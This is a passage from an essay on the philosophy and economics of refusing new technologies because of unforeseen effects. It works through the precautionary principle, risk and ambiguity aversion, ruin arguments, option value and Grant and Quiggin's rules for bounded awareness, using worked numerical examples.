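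Many technologies, unlike policies, also spread through individual choices. People decide for themselves whether to buy a smartphone, and can stop using it if they regret it. A reader commenting on the Econlib article argued that officials with limited knowledge are less likely to improve matters by accident than millions of people using trial and error. Where this process works, Friedman's objection is much weaker, because users learn from the results and nobody has to know a technology's total effect in advance.

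However, users can't learn about all of a technology's effects by using it. Nobody could discover damage to the ozone layer by using a refrigerator. When the effects fall on other people or take decades to appear, a million separate buyers are relying on hope as much as policymakers are. Solar geoengineering would have no separate users, since everyone shares the same climate, so Friedman's reply applies to it almost unchanged.

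Friedman's argument applies to bans as well. He defined a technocracy as a polity that aims to solve, mitigate or prevent social and economic problems, and he thought that governments do this mainly by regulation. Banning a technology to prevent harm is therefore a technocratic policy, even if voters demanded the ban and experts didn't, because Friedman's idea of technocracy covers ordinary people as well as experts (Moore 2021, *Architects and Engineers*). So anyone who uses his argument to support a ban must show that the ban's unforeseen costs won't outweigh its benefits.

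### Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a related objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. One of his examples is the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, which says that activities should not proceed when their potential adverse effects "are not fully understood". Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, replies that in the cases that matter every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. A rule against every step that carries such a risk would forbid the technology, its regulation, and everything in between. For instance, according to a book Sunstein cites, someone who eats organic food to avoid the supposed dangers of genetically modified crops may be taking a greater risk.

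Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and miss others. Like Bostrom and Ord, he blames loss aversion, which leads people to neglect the benefits they give up by refusing a change. He adds that people often believe nature is benign and danger comes mostly from human interference, and that they overlook the wider effects of regulation itself.

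Weaker versions of the principle escape this objection. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 is harder to classify because it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, but the text in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* also calls for an examination of all the alternatives, "including no action". If that examination covers the risks of doing nothing, the statement requires people to compare risks, as Sunstein wants.

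Sunstein's objection shows that nobody can assume refusal is the safe option without looking into it. But even if every option carries risks, one may carry far more than the others, so the objection leaves E[S] unknown.

### What would break the tie

To get further, someone has to find a reason to expect the unforeseen effects of acting to be better or worse than those of not acting, with no equally good reason to expect the opposite. For an opponent who maximises expected value, the expected difference must also outweigh K.

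In *Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies* (2011), Hansson proposes that once a mere possibility argument has been through tests of symmetry, people should judge how serious it is by three features: novelty, effects without limits in space or time, and interference with complex systems.

Novelty alone gives an expected-value maximiser no reason to favour or oppose a technology. It may make both good and bad surprises larger. If a familiar technology brings a surprise of +5 or −5 at even odds, and a novel one brings +500 or −500 at the same odds, the average is zero in both cases. A similar point applies to effects without limits, since a useful discovery can spread as widely as a pollutant.

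The opponent has a more promising argument when a technology interferes with a complex system, especially if the system is in balance, as Hansson's earlier paper specifies. When something already works well, there may be more ways for a change to damage it than to improve it. An advocate can argue in turn that people usually try to repeat welcome surprises and stop harmful ones, which would make surprises better on average if people notice the harm in time.

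## Which reasons for refusal do not depend on surprises being mostly bad?

An opponent of a technology can accept that its surprises average zero and that K is positive, and still want to refuse it. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify refusal. O'Hara (2014), in *Conservatism, Epistemology, Risk and Mind*, defends a conservatism based on how little people know about society, but he concedes that this ignorance isn't enough. He adds a second principle, that societies should be averse to risk when they consider change and that innovators should bear the burden of proof. One of his grounds is that people typically undervalue society as it is. This amounts to saying that they overestimate K, and the aversion to risk still needs a separate defence.

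### Risk aversion

People are *risk averse* if they prefer a guaranteed sum to a gamble that pays the same sum on average. Economists usually explain this by saying that extra money does people less good the more they already have. They represent the idea with a *utility function*, which measures how good a given amount of wealth is for its owner and rises more slowly as wealth grows. If utility is the square root of wealth, for example, quadrupling someone's wealth only doubles their utility.

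Suppose a society has wealth of 100 and is considering a technology with a K of 2, whose surprises are equally likely to be worth +60 or −60. If it adopts the technology, it will end up with either 162 or 42. The average is 102, so someone who maximises expected wealth would accept. Now suppose utility is the square root of wealth. The square roots of 162 and 42 are about 12.73 and 6.48, which average 9.60, while the square root of 100 is 10. Someone who maximises expected utility would therefore refuse, and would go on refusing until K passed 9.

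This reason weakens quickly as the stakes shrink. With the same wealth and utility function, surprises of size *s* require a K above *s*²/400, so surprises a tenth as large need a K only a hundredth as large. If a technology might gain or lose the society 6% of its wealth, any K above 0.09 is enough. Most people are much more cautious than this about small gambles. The statistician Andrew Gelman has long complained that economists attribute such caution to the declining value of money, an explanation he says everybody knows doesn't work (Gelman (2014)). A reader commenting on *Rabin's Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests more simply that some people turn down a small favourable bet because they hate gambling and losing upsets them. That may be a good reason for a person to avoid casinos, but it is a weak reason for a whole country to go without a useful technology.

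It is also debatable whether this kind of risk aversion is independent of surprises being harmful on average. The surprises in the example average zero in money, but a gain of 60 adds about 2.65 to utility and a loss of 60 subtracts about 3.68, so on average they reduce utility. If "value" means what matters to people, the objector does have a pessimistic prior, though it follows from the shape of the utility function and needs no evidence about technology.

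Other theories allow a more thorough aversion to risk. *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty* (Quiggin 2004) describes *rank-dependent utility*, in which the weight people give an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability. Someone might give the worse of two equally likely outcomes a weight of 0.6. The change in the example then scores 0.4 × 62 − 0.6 × 58 = −10, even if each unit of wealth matters as much as the last. The philosophers Stefánsson and Bradley note that theories of this family can separate people's attitudes to risk itself from their desire for particular goods, as many people think a theory should. An objector who reasons this way doesn't need to be pessimistic about surprises, whatever the unit, but does need a reason to give bad outcomes extra weight. Quiggin's own version also gives extra weight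 to the best outcomes, so its effect on a decision is less clear, although he thinks it generally counts against risky options.

Brennan and Hamlin (2004), in *Analytic Conservatism*, applied similar reasoning to politics. They treated a bias towards the status quo as a key part of the conservative disposition and asked when it would be good for many people to have it. According to Taylor (2013), in *Analytic radicalism*, their justification rests on concave value functions, meaning curves that bend downwards like the square root, which produce what he calls "quasi-risk aversion". For example, suppose the harm from having the wrong level of public spending is the square of its distance from the ideal level. A society 3 steps away suffers a harm of 9. If a reform is equally likely to move it one step closer or one step further away, the harm will become either 4 or 16, an average of 10. Even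 someone with no dislike of risk should therefore leave things alone, and the same is true from any starting point more than a step from the ideal.

Taylor replied that the argument changes if people can leave, because moving to a better-run jurisdiction when a reform fails limits their losses. He argues that when losses are limited in this way, risk-neutral people will behave as if they were risk-seeking, and that a radical disposition to reform can be justified in some circumstances. In the first example, if the society could abandon the technology before its wealth fell below 95, the possible results would be 162 and 95, the average utility would be about 11.24, and even the risk-averse person would accept. Brooks (2015), in *Analytic conservatism and analytic radicalism*, re-examined both arguments and pointed out their implicit assumptions.

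Taylor's reply helps a technology's advocates more when people can easily withdraw from the technology. A household can replace a disappointing refrigerator, but the CFCs that have leaked from the old one stay in the atmosphere for decades.

Risk aversion also does not automatically favor the status quo, which may be the riskier option. In an online discussion published by Liberty Fund (2020), one contributor agreed that people know little about the consequences of reform, but imagined a radical replying that people may equally be underestimating the risks of leaving things alone. If refusing the technology would also bring surprises of +60 or −60, the status quo would score 9.49, slightly below the 9.60 for the change. A risk-averse objector therefore has to argue that refusal has the narrower range of outcomes.

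### Ambiguity aversion

These calculations assumed even odds, but nobody knows the odds of a good surprise. Economists call a choice *ambiguous* when people don't know the probabilities, and many people dislike ambiguity in itself. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether they have to bet on red or on black. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify both preferences, because if red is less likely than one half, black must be more likely.

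In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits this behaviour. Under the rule, a person works out the expected utility of each act under every set of probabilities they find plausible, then chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest.

Suppose K is 10, the surprises are +100 or −100, and the chance of harm could plausibly be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. At 0.3 the change is worth 10 + 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 50. At 0.7 it is worth 10 + 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100 = −30. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, its score is the lowest value in this range, −30. If the status quo is worth zero whatever happens, a person who follows the rule refuses the change, even though the plausible chances of harm are centred on one half. Without such a rule, someone with the imprecise credences that Greaves describes might have no way to decide.

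The person doesn't believe that harm is 70% likely. If offered a bet that paid out when the surprise was bad, they would judge it as though the chance of harm were only 30%. Because they are cautious in both directions, their refusal doesn't depend on expecting surprises to be mostly bad.

The refusal does depend on how wide the range is. If the plausible chance of harm ran only from 0.46 to 0.54, the change would score +2 and the person would accept it. If they had no idea at all and allowed any chance from 0 to 1, it would score −90, even if the good surprise were worth a million. It's hard to say what range is right for effects nobody has thought of. Someone who takes their ignorance seriously will tend to widen it, and with a very wide range they would refuse almost anything that could go badly.

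Even with a sensible range, the example works only because it counts the status quo as zero, when the status quo is ambiguous too. Quiggin gives the example of nuclear power. If governments restrict it, utilities may burn more coal, and the possible bad effects of both are poorly understood. Suppose that refusing a technology also has unforeseen effects, worth +100 or −100 with the same range of odds. The worst figure for refusing is then −40, so the change, at −30, is the better choice. If the surprises from refusing were only half as large, its worst figure would be −20 and refusal would win. Here too, the objector must show that the unknowns of refusing are smaller.

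They might try to avoid this by applying the rule to E[S], which compares the two options. But then the answer depends on where society starts. If E[S] lies between −40 and +40, moving from the status quo to the technology is worth −30 at worst, so society should stay where it is. Once it has the technology, giving it up is worth −50 at worst, so it should keep it. Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test to expose preferences of this kind. An objector could adopt the preference openly, by accepting a change only if its worst case beats the best case of the status quo. That rule is consistent, but the objector would then be assuming the privilege for existing arrangements that they set out to defend.

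### What the precautionary principle asks for

In public debate, people who fear harms whose probability they can't estimate usually appeal to the precautionary principle. Quiggin cites a 1999 survey that identified fourteen definitions of it, and they differ considerably in how strict they are.

The modest versions of the precautionary principle only rule out using uncertainty as an excuse for delay. In the Bergen Declaration of 1990, ministers at the UN Economic Commission for Europe stated that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone measures against environmental degradation. The philosopher Rupert Read calls this perhaps the most widely accepted version for public policy (Read, in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*). The Rio Declaration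 repeated it two years later but limited it to "cost-effective" measures. Both texts concern threats that somebody has identified, even if the evidence is incomplete. They are useful against a polluter who demands proof before cutting emissions, but they give little support to the objection that a technology may do something nobody has imagined.

More demanding versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof. Christine Todd Whitman, then governor of New Jersey and later head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, wanted to move it from people who advocate protection to people who propose "an action that may be harmful". The Wingspread statement takes a similar position. Quiggin observes that a liberal society usually presumes the reverse, and lets people and companies do as they like until someone produces enough evidence that they endanger others.

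Scientific convention can reinforce that presumption. A researcher testing whether a chemical causes illness normally assumes that it doesn't, and drops this assumption only if the data contradict it with, say, 95% confidence. This guards against reporting effects that don't exist. Quiggin notes that such caution makes sense only where failing to find an effect leaves people with the safe option. That may not be so when the chemical stays on sale unless researchers find harm.

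There is a reasonable case for asking innovators to investigate the harms that people can describe. But nobody can prove the absence of a harm that nobody has thought of, so a company that had to rule out unforeseen harms could never sell anything new. Such a requirement would amount to a prohibition, and it would be open to Sunstein's objection that it forbids every option.

Quiggin prefers to treat the precautionary principle as a constraint on how officials make decisions rather than a rule for choosing the right one, because he thinks formal estimates tend to be too optimistic about poorly understood problems. This argument, which he developed further with Simon Grant, assumes that what the estimates leave out tends to be bad, so it can't help an objector who grants that good and bad surprises balance out on average.

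### Ruin

A strict precautionary principle may be easier to defend if it covers fewer cases. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) proposes that society should refuse an action with a suspected risk of severe, global harm unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. This rule would apply only where the harm could amount to *ruin*, a loss from which there is no recovery, such as a gambler losing his whole fortune or a species dying out. For local or reversible harms, Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

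Taleb and colleagues begin with what happens when people take a small risk of ruin repeatedly. A person who takes a 1% chance of ruin once will probably be fine, but their chance of surviving is about 37% if they take it 100 times (0.99^100) and under 1% if they take it 500 times. Taleb and colleagues use a smaller risk, one in ten thousand, which leaves the same 37% chance of survival after 10,000 exposures. Each risk looks reasonable on its own, and someone who accepts one for that reason would accept the next for the same reason. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

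They also count the harm from ruin as infinite because it lasts for all future time. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can offset.

Their third argument bears most directly on unforeseen effects. Greater uncertainty needn't change the average outcome, but it makes ruin more likely, because only the bad end of the range determines whether anyone survives. Suppose that a technology has a K of 10, that its surprises follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that a total loss of 100 would be ruin. Doubling the curve's standard deviation from 30 to 60 raises the chance of ruin from about 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 30, even though the expected value of the surprises is still zero. Read concludes that people who think climate models are unreliable should want more precaution in climate policy, because the models could be wrong in either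 direction.

Taleb and colleagues claim that scientists can apply this reason for refusal without predicting what the harm would be, because how a system's parts connect shows whether harm could spread through all of it. They contrast *thin-tailed* quantities, such as human weight, where no single case makes much difference to the total, with *fat-tailed* ones, such as wealth, where one person can have more than two billion others combined. Harms tend to have fat tails when shocks spread from one part of a system to another, as in the financial crisis of 2008, and a single event can then do more harm than all the others combined.

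Their sorting of actual hazards shows what they have in mind:

- Genetically modified (GM) crops qualify. They can spread uncontrollably and cross with wild plants, and by 2014 they made up almost 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans in the United States. Taleb and colleagues add that selective breeding lets harmful varieties die out locally, while engineers can put a new gene into a large share of the world's food within a few years.
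- Nuclear power on a small scale does not qualify. An accident could be terrible, but it would be local, and researchers have studied the risks extensively. In large quantities it might qualify.
- Vaccines do not qualify, and neither do antibiotics as long as people use them on a limited scale.

Critics have disputed the entry for GM crops most, and with some reason. If a crop spreads widely, any harm it does could be widespread, but for that harm to be unrecoverable, there must also be some mechanism that would destroy the food supply or the ecosystem beyond repair. A test based on spread alone would flag far too much. CFCs mix through the entire atmosphere, so such a test could have flagged them before anyone suspected damage to the ozone layer, but it would also have flagged every other long-lived gas.

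The argument from repetition also has a gap, because ruin becomes certain only if the risks keep coming and don't shrink fast enough. If a society takes a 1% risk, then one of 0.5%, then 0.25%, and keeps halving the risk forever, its chance of surviving them all is about 98%. The argument therefore supports a limit on the total risk that a society accepts over time. Such a limit might allow a society to approve one very valuable technology with a small risk of ruin, but not to approve such technologies routinely.

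The main problem is that refusal can also carry a risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues mention meteor impacts as a likely cause of past mass extinctions. A civilization that had refused to develop rockets, for fear of where they might lead, would have no means of deflecting an asteroid. If both adopting and refusing a technology could end in ruin, both have an infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses cannot settle the choice. People then have to compare the probabilities of ruin. If adoption carries a 1 in 10,000 chance and refusal a 1 in 5,000 chance, someone who cares only about survival should adopt.

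Taleb and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that the world needs GM crops to prevent famine. They call it deceitful and liken it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. Hunger, they say, comes from bad economic and agricultural policies, and the United States could relieve it by turning less of its corn into fuel. This reply may be fair for GM crops, but it doesn't cover technologies that would protect against ruin.

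Taleb and colleagues regard the risk from nature as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. But most species died out even though life in some form survived, and, as with the Australopithecus example, only survivors are around to cite the record. Refusing a new technology today would also leave people in an industrial civilization rather than return them to nature, and by Taleb and colleagues' own account, that civilization is already so interconnected that shocks can spread across the globe.

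Read comes close to conceding the point. Critics say that precaution would keep everyone at home for fear of traffic. He answers that staying at home forever also has dire risks, so people have to ask what is precautionary "on balance". That is sensible, and it means that a suspected risk of ruin isn't enough reason to refuse a technology until someone has looked at the risks of refusing it.

### Irreversibility and learning

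So far each objector has made a single choice about whether to adopt or refuse a technology permanently. In practice a society can often wait, or try the technology on a small scale first. Even someone who maximises expected value and is not averse to risk may then have a reason to refuse it for now.

The best choice usually depends on facts that people don't yet know. An action that leaves their options open, unlike an irreversible one, lets them use those facts when they arrive. Economists call this advantage *option value*, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right but not the obligation to buy something later. Quiggin credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to Henry, who published separately in 1974, and says that Gollier, Jullien and Treich developed it in more detail in 2000.

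Suppose again that K is 10 and that the surprise will be +100 or −100 at even odds, so the technology will be worth either 110 or −90. Waiting a few years would reduce the value of adopting it by 4, because people would go without its benefits in the meantime.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, irreversibly | ½ × 110 + ½ × (−90) | 10 |
| Wait, learn whether the surprise is good, adopt only if it is | ½ × 106 + ½ × 0 | 53 |
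| Start a trial, stop after losing 5 if the surprise is bad | ½ × 110 + ½ × (−5) | 52.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, adopt anyway | ½ × 106 + ½ × (−94) | 6 |

Immediate adoption has a positive expected value, but it is still a mistake if either of the middle two choices is available. Waiting is worth so much because it removes the bad outcome and keeps almost all of the good one. It beats adopting at once if there is more than about a 9% chance that the delay will reveal which kind of surprise is coming.

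This reason only justifies postponing a technology temporarily. A moratorium based on it should come with a plan for learning something and some idea of when to stop looking. The open letter against solar geoengineering does not fit this reasoning well, since its signatories say that people can never fully know the risks. If they mean that waiting would not help, their case belongs in the last row of the table, where delay loses 4 and achieves nothing.

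Delaying a technology may not reveal its unforeseen effects. A regulator who waits for the results of a drug trial knows what question the trial will answer, but nobody is studying an effect that nobody has thought of, and it may be discovered only after the technology is in wide use. If governments had delayed CFCs for ten years in the 1930s, they would still have been decades away from learning that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Waiting can still help if science in general is advancing quickly or if another country adopts the technology first.

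Otherwise a trial is the better choice. O'Hara recommends something similar when he says that change should be incremental, reversible where possible, and rigorously evaluated before the next step. In the example, a trial is better than waiting whenever the loss before stopping is smaller than the benefits people would miss by waiting. But a trial has to be able to reveal the problem while it is still small. A trial of a few thousand refrigerators would have seemed successful, because so few would have done no detectable damage to the ozone layer.

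Where people can stop in time, greater uncertainty makes a technology more worth trying. If the surprises were +200 or −200, adopting irreversibly would still be worth 10, but the trial would be worth 102.5, because the loss stays at 5 however bad the surprise is, while the gain grows with the size of a good one. Option value can therefore support experiments with uncertain technologies as well as opposition to irreversible changes.

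### Imposing risks without consent

The people who gain from a technology may not be the people harmed by its surprises, but all of these calculations treat society as a single gambler that collects the winnings and bears the losses. Taleb and colleagues remark that whether a person bets the farm is generally their own affair. Good odds do not give that person the same freedom to bet someone else's farm, and Read writes that "it's just not okay to gamble with some kinds of harms".

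One objection is that some people expose others to unknown effects without asking them. A person can hold this objection without any belief about how surprises turn out on average. It applies weakly to a product that each person can decline, such as a smartphone, and strongly to solar geoengineering, which nobody could opt out of. It is strongest for effects that reach people not yet born.

An absolute rule against imposing risks on people without their consent would forbid much of ordinary life. Anyone who drives a car imposes a small risk on pedestrians who never agreed to it. A workable rule would have to require less than everyone's consent, such as a majority vote or a fair share of the benefits for those who bear the risks.

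Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that when people don't know in advance who will gain from a reform, they may vote against one that a majority would support once it was in place, even if all the voters are rational and none is averse to risk. Suppose 40 people out of 100 know that a reform will bring them 5 each. Of the other 60, 20 will also gain 5 and 40 will lose 4, but none knows which group they are in. Each of the 60 expects to lose 1 on average, so the reform fails by 60 votes to 40. Had it passed, 60 people would have gained and voted to keep it, and the total gain across all 100 would have been 140. Unforeseen effects make this more likely because they are one reason people can't tell in advance who will benefit.

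Refusal also imposes risks on people without their consent. If an international ban on solar geoengineering held, people in very hot countries would live with whatever warming the technology might have prevented, and many of them would have had no say in the ban.

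## How can a decision take account of effects that nobody can name?

To work out an expected value, someone has to list the possible outcomes and give each one a probability and a value, so an effect that nobody has thought of is left out. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give an example from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the disease but not how it spread, so however carefully they weighed the pros and cons, they would not have connected it with the bowls.

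We can assume that a surprise will be worth +100 or −100 at even odds and calculate what follows, but it is much harder to say where a real decision-maker could get such figures. More evidence may not help either. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, people learn by ruling out possibilities and raising the probabilities of those that remain, so they can't use it to add a possibility that wasn't on their list. If the doctors had listed only "the ants get in" and "the ants stay out", a ward full of fever would not have helped them decide between the two.

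Grant and Quiggin (2012) point out in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* that if people judge choices only by the outcomes listed in their analysis, no choice can do better than the one with the highest expected value. Any precaution against unlisted effects will therefore look like a waste or, at best, seem to make no difference. People can justify such a precaution only if they have some reason from outside the analysis to think that the analysis is incomplete.

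### Inferring that something is missing

Standard logic doesn't supply that reason. *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) shows that in the usual formal models of belief, a person can't believe that there is something she hasn't thought of. In those models, she believes a claim if it is true in every course of events she considers possible, and each of these is made up entirely of things she has thought of.

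Experience can give people a reason to expect effects they cannot name. People expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has. In the same way, anyone who has been surprised can see that she had overlooked something, and can infer that she is probably overlooking something now. She can also see other people overlooking things she knows about, and has little reason to think she is different.

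This inference shows that there will probably be surprises, which hardly anyone disputes, but it doesn't show whether they will be good or bad. Congleton (2011) argues in *Coping with Unpleasant Surprises in a Complex World* that ignorance produces both kinds. He represents an outcome as the sum of several factors, only some of which the decision-maker knows about. Suppose four factors contribute 3, 2, −4 and −1, so the true total is zero. Someone who knows only the first two will estimate 5, which is too optimistic and less accurate than the guess of zero she might have made knowing nothing. If all the signs were reversed, she would be too pessimistic by the same amount.

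Congleton also observes that societies have standing institutions for dealing with unpleasant surprises. This suggests that such surprises are common, but it doesn't show that they outnumber pleasant ones, because people don't need help recovering from pleasant surprises.

### Two rules for an incomplete analysis

Grant and Quiggin model a decision-maker who must approve or reject a project and can pay for a study first. They draw the problem as a tree. The first branches represent the effects the project might have, the next represent her choice of whether to commission the study, and the last represent her choice to approve or reject the project. She can see only some of the branches. Some similar projects she dealt with in the past brought bad surprises, so she infers that this tree has hidden branches too.

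A decision-maker can't calculate the value of the branches of her decision tree that are hidden from her. So she uses a rule of thumb to exclude some of her options, then picks the one with the highest expected value from the rest. Grant and Quiggin suggest thinking of the rule as advice from somebody who can see the whole tree to somebody who can follow the advice but couldn't understand the tree.

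They state the model in symbols, but an example with numbers is easier to follow. Suppose the project brings a benefit of 10, the study costs 1, and rejecting the project is worth zero whatever nature has settled on. There are four cases:

| Nature's choice | Probability | What a study would report | Value of approving without a study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage of 200 that nobody has imagined | 0.1 | High hazard | −190 |
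| No damage | 0.4 | High hazard | +10 |
| Damage of 20 that people know about | 0.1 | Low hazard | −10 |
| No damage | 0.4 | Low hazard | +10 |

A naive chooser ignores the possibility of hidden branches. Grant and Quiggin assume that she correctly puts the overall chance of damage at 20%, but thinks the damage can only be 20. She values the project at 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6 and approves it. She doesn't pay for a study, because she can't think of any finding that would change her mind. The true expected value of approving is 10 − 0.1 × 200 − 0.1 × 20 = −12.

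Grant and Quiggin's *strong rule* applies when there is a secure option, meaning one not open to surprises. The decision-maker must then exclude every option that is open to bad surprises. In the example, she rejects the project without a study and gets zero. She can't commission the study, because it might reveal a hazard and leave her worse off by the cost of the study. Grant and Quiggin call this "somewhat perverse", since the reason for caution was that people didn't understand the consequences.

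Their *modified rule* makes an exception for a plan that includes a *fallback option*, a way to withdraw at a limited, known cost if a bad surprise appears. The decision-maker can now commission the study and reject the project if the report is bad. Half the time the study reports a low hazard. The chance of damage is then 0.1/0.5, or 20%, and the damage can only be 20, so approving is worth 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6. The other half of the time it reports a high hazard, and she rejects the project because approving would be worth 10 − 0.2 × 200 = −30. Her expected value is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 2.

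This gain is option value, but the decision-maker can't calculate it in advance because she doesn't know what the study might find. She commissions the study because a rule of thumb allows her to and because she knows she can lose at most 1 by doing so.

### When each rule does better

Grant and Quiggin compare the rules from the viewpoint of someone who can see the whole tree. They call a rule *ecologically rational* if its true expected value is higher than the alternative's. The term comes from psychology, where it describes a rule of thumb that suits the environment in which people use it.

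The strong rule does better than naive approval exactly when the true value of naive approval is below zero. In the example that depends on the size of the unimagined damage:

| Unimagined damage | Naive approval | Strong rule | Modified rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 70 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 200 | −12 | 0 | 2 |

The strong rule does better than naive approval only when the unimagined damage is more than 80, which is four times the worst damage anyone foresaw. If the unimagined damage is below 60, approving without a study is best, even though the project could still cause harm that nobody foresaw.

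Grant and Quiggin prove that the modified rule does better than the strong rule if a bad surprise is less likely than not and withdrawing costs less than the project's expected gain after paying for the precaution. They think a surprise is unlikely more or less by definition. The condition on probability is also stricter than it needs to be. In the example, the study finds the unimagined hazard exactly half the time, which just fails the condition, but the modified rule still earns 2. The decision-maker expects to gain 5 when the study finds nothing new and loses 1 when it finds the hazard, so she gains on average as long as the chance of a bad surprise is below 5/6, or about 83%.

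The weak point is the study. In the model it always reveals the hazard if there is one. Suppose instead that it sometimes fails and reports a low hazard regardless. The decision-maker then approves the project blindly, with an expected loss of 13 including the cost of the study. For the modified rule to do better than outright refusal, the study has to work at least 87% of the time. That is a demanding standard for a search when nobody knows what to look for. A study of CFCs in the 1930s, for example, would almost certainly have missed the threat to the ozone layer, which scientists did not identify until 1974. (Even an unreliable study is better than none for somebody who is going to approve anyway. In the example it pays for itself if it works more than 7% of the time.)

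The rules also affect who looks for surprises. Grant and Quiggin consider a company that would receive the project's benefit and pay for the study, while the public would bear any damage. If the regulator approves every project that nobody has shown to be harmful, the company has no reason to commission a study, because it could only get the project rejected. If the regulator rejects every project that comes without a study, the company gets nothing unless it commissions one. A study costs 1 and gives the company a 50% chance of receiving 10, so the company expects to gain 4 and pays for it.

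Grant and Quiggin interpret the precautionary principle's burden of proof on innovators in this way. It partly answers the complaint that no company can prove the absence of a harm nobody has imagined, because the company has to show instead that it searched seriously. But the regulator still has to decide whether the search was serious enough, and is no better placed than anyone else to know what the search missed.

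### Which option is free of surprises?

The strong rule excludes every option unless one of them is secure, which was Sunstein's objection to strict versions of the precautionary principle. Grant and Quiggin accept that the rule needs a secure option, and they assume in their example that rejecting the project is one. In practice, an objector can't assume this, because rejecting a project has unforeseen effects too.

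*Carbon Pricing and the Precautionary Principle* (Quiggin, 2013) applies the two rules to climate change and concludes that the secure option is to stabilize the atmosphere rather than carry on as before. Quiggin argues that economists understand the costs of reducing emissions fairly well. His central estimate is that cutting emissions by 90% between 2010 and 2050 would cost about 3% of national income, roughly one year's growth. The climate's response to continued emissions is much less well understood, and he thinks there are probably dangers that nobody has considered. The model depends on which option is free of surprises, so he treats stabilizing the atmosphere as the status quo, even though it would require large changes to the economy.

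Quiggin's view that the costs won't bring large surprises is itself a judgement about things nobody has thought of. He gives it some support by showing that the estimated loss stays small even if people are less willing to cut their energy use than he assumed. But this tests a known uncertainty, and a policy this large could affect society in ways that no estimate of energy demand would capture.

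He also recommends stabilizing greenhouse gases at a level low enough to leave a fallback option. If the climate then produced a bad surprise, governments could cut emissions rapidly, plant trees on a large scale, or inject reflective particles into the stratosphere, which is a form of solar geoengineering. He warns that these measures would be expensive and could have unforeseen side effects. Some scientists want to rule out solar geoengineering because of its unknown effects, but here it is a possible response to the unknown effects of greenhouse gases. It doesn't strictly meet the definition of a fallback option, because its cost has no known limit.

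### If the surprise is a gain

The strong rule looks sensible in the example partly because the only unimagined effect is a disaster. Suppose that effect is a gain of 200 instead, with everything else unchanged. Approving is now worth 10 + 0.1 × 200 − 0.1 × 20 = 28. The naive chooser still expects 6, so she approves and does far better than she expected. Somebody who always refuses when there might be a surprise gives up 28 and probably never learns of the loss.

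The modified rule does much less harm when a decision-maker wrongly expects a bad surprise. She commissions the study, finds no unimagined hazard, and approves the project, which is worth 27 after the study's cost. Her mistake loses her 1, compared with 28 under the strong rule. I think this is a better argument for the modified rule than Grant and Quiggin's own, because people who disagree about whether surprises are mostly good or bad can accept it, as long as the study is cheap and reasonably reliable.

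If a study isn't possible, the decision depends on what proportion of surprises are bad. Suppose the unimagined effect still has a probability of 0.1 but may be either +200 or −200. If the two are equally likely, approving is worth 8. Refusing is better only if more than 70% of surprises are bad.

The decision-maker can't work out from the model whether she is above or below that figure. Grant and Quiggin write that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks will underestimate the downsides of poorly understood choices. They assume that she has learned from experience that her kind of project brings unpleasant surprises. Whether past technologies give people grounds for such a belief is a historical question that a theorem can't settle.

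A decision-maker could also easily have the evidence that triggers the strong rule without having any evidence that it is a good rule. To trigger it, she needs inductive support for the claim that some unconsidered event could leave her worse off than the secure option. Under Grant and Quiggin's definition, she has that support if the claim was true at least once before and she doesn't believe it was ever false. A single bad surprise may be enough, since people can hardly ever establish that nothing unconsidered could have gone wrong. By the same standard, one pleasant surprise supports the claim that some unconsidered event could leave her better off. But the strong rule beats naive approval only if surprises are bad enough on average to outweigh the foreseen benefits.

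### An extreme form of pessimism

In 2015 the two economists derived versions of both rules from axioms, which are basic conditions on a person's preferences. They added two outcomes to the ordinary ones. One stands for any unforeseen bad consequence and ranks below the worst foreseen outcome, while the other stands for any unforeseen good consequence and ranks above the best foreseen outcome.

The axioms then sort a person's options into three groups. Options that could have an unforeseen bad consequence rank lowest, even if they could also have unforeseen good ones. Options whose only possible unforeseen consequences are good rank highest, and the rest rank in the middle.

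In the example, the worst foreseen result is a loss of 11, which happens if the decision-maker pays for the study, approves the project and suffers the known damage. Someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms would rather lose 11 for certain than approve a project that might have an unforeseen bad consequence, however unlikely she thinks it is. The chance of an enormous unforeseen benefit wouldn't change her mind. Very few people treat unforeseen effects this way in their own lives, or they would never move house or take a new job.

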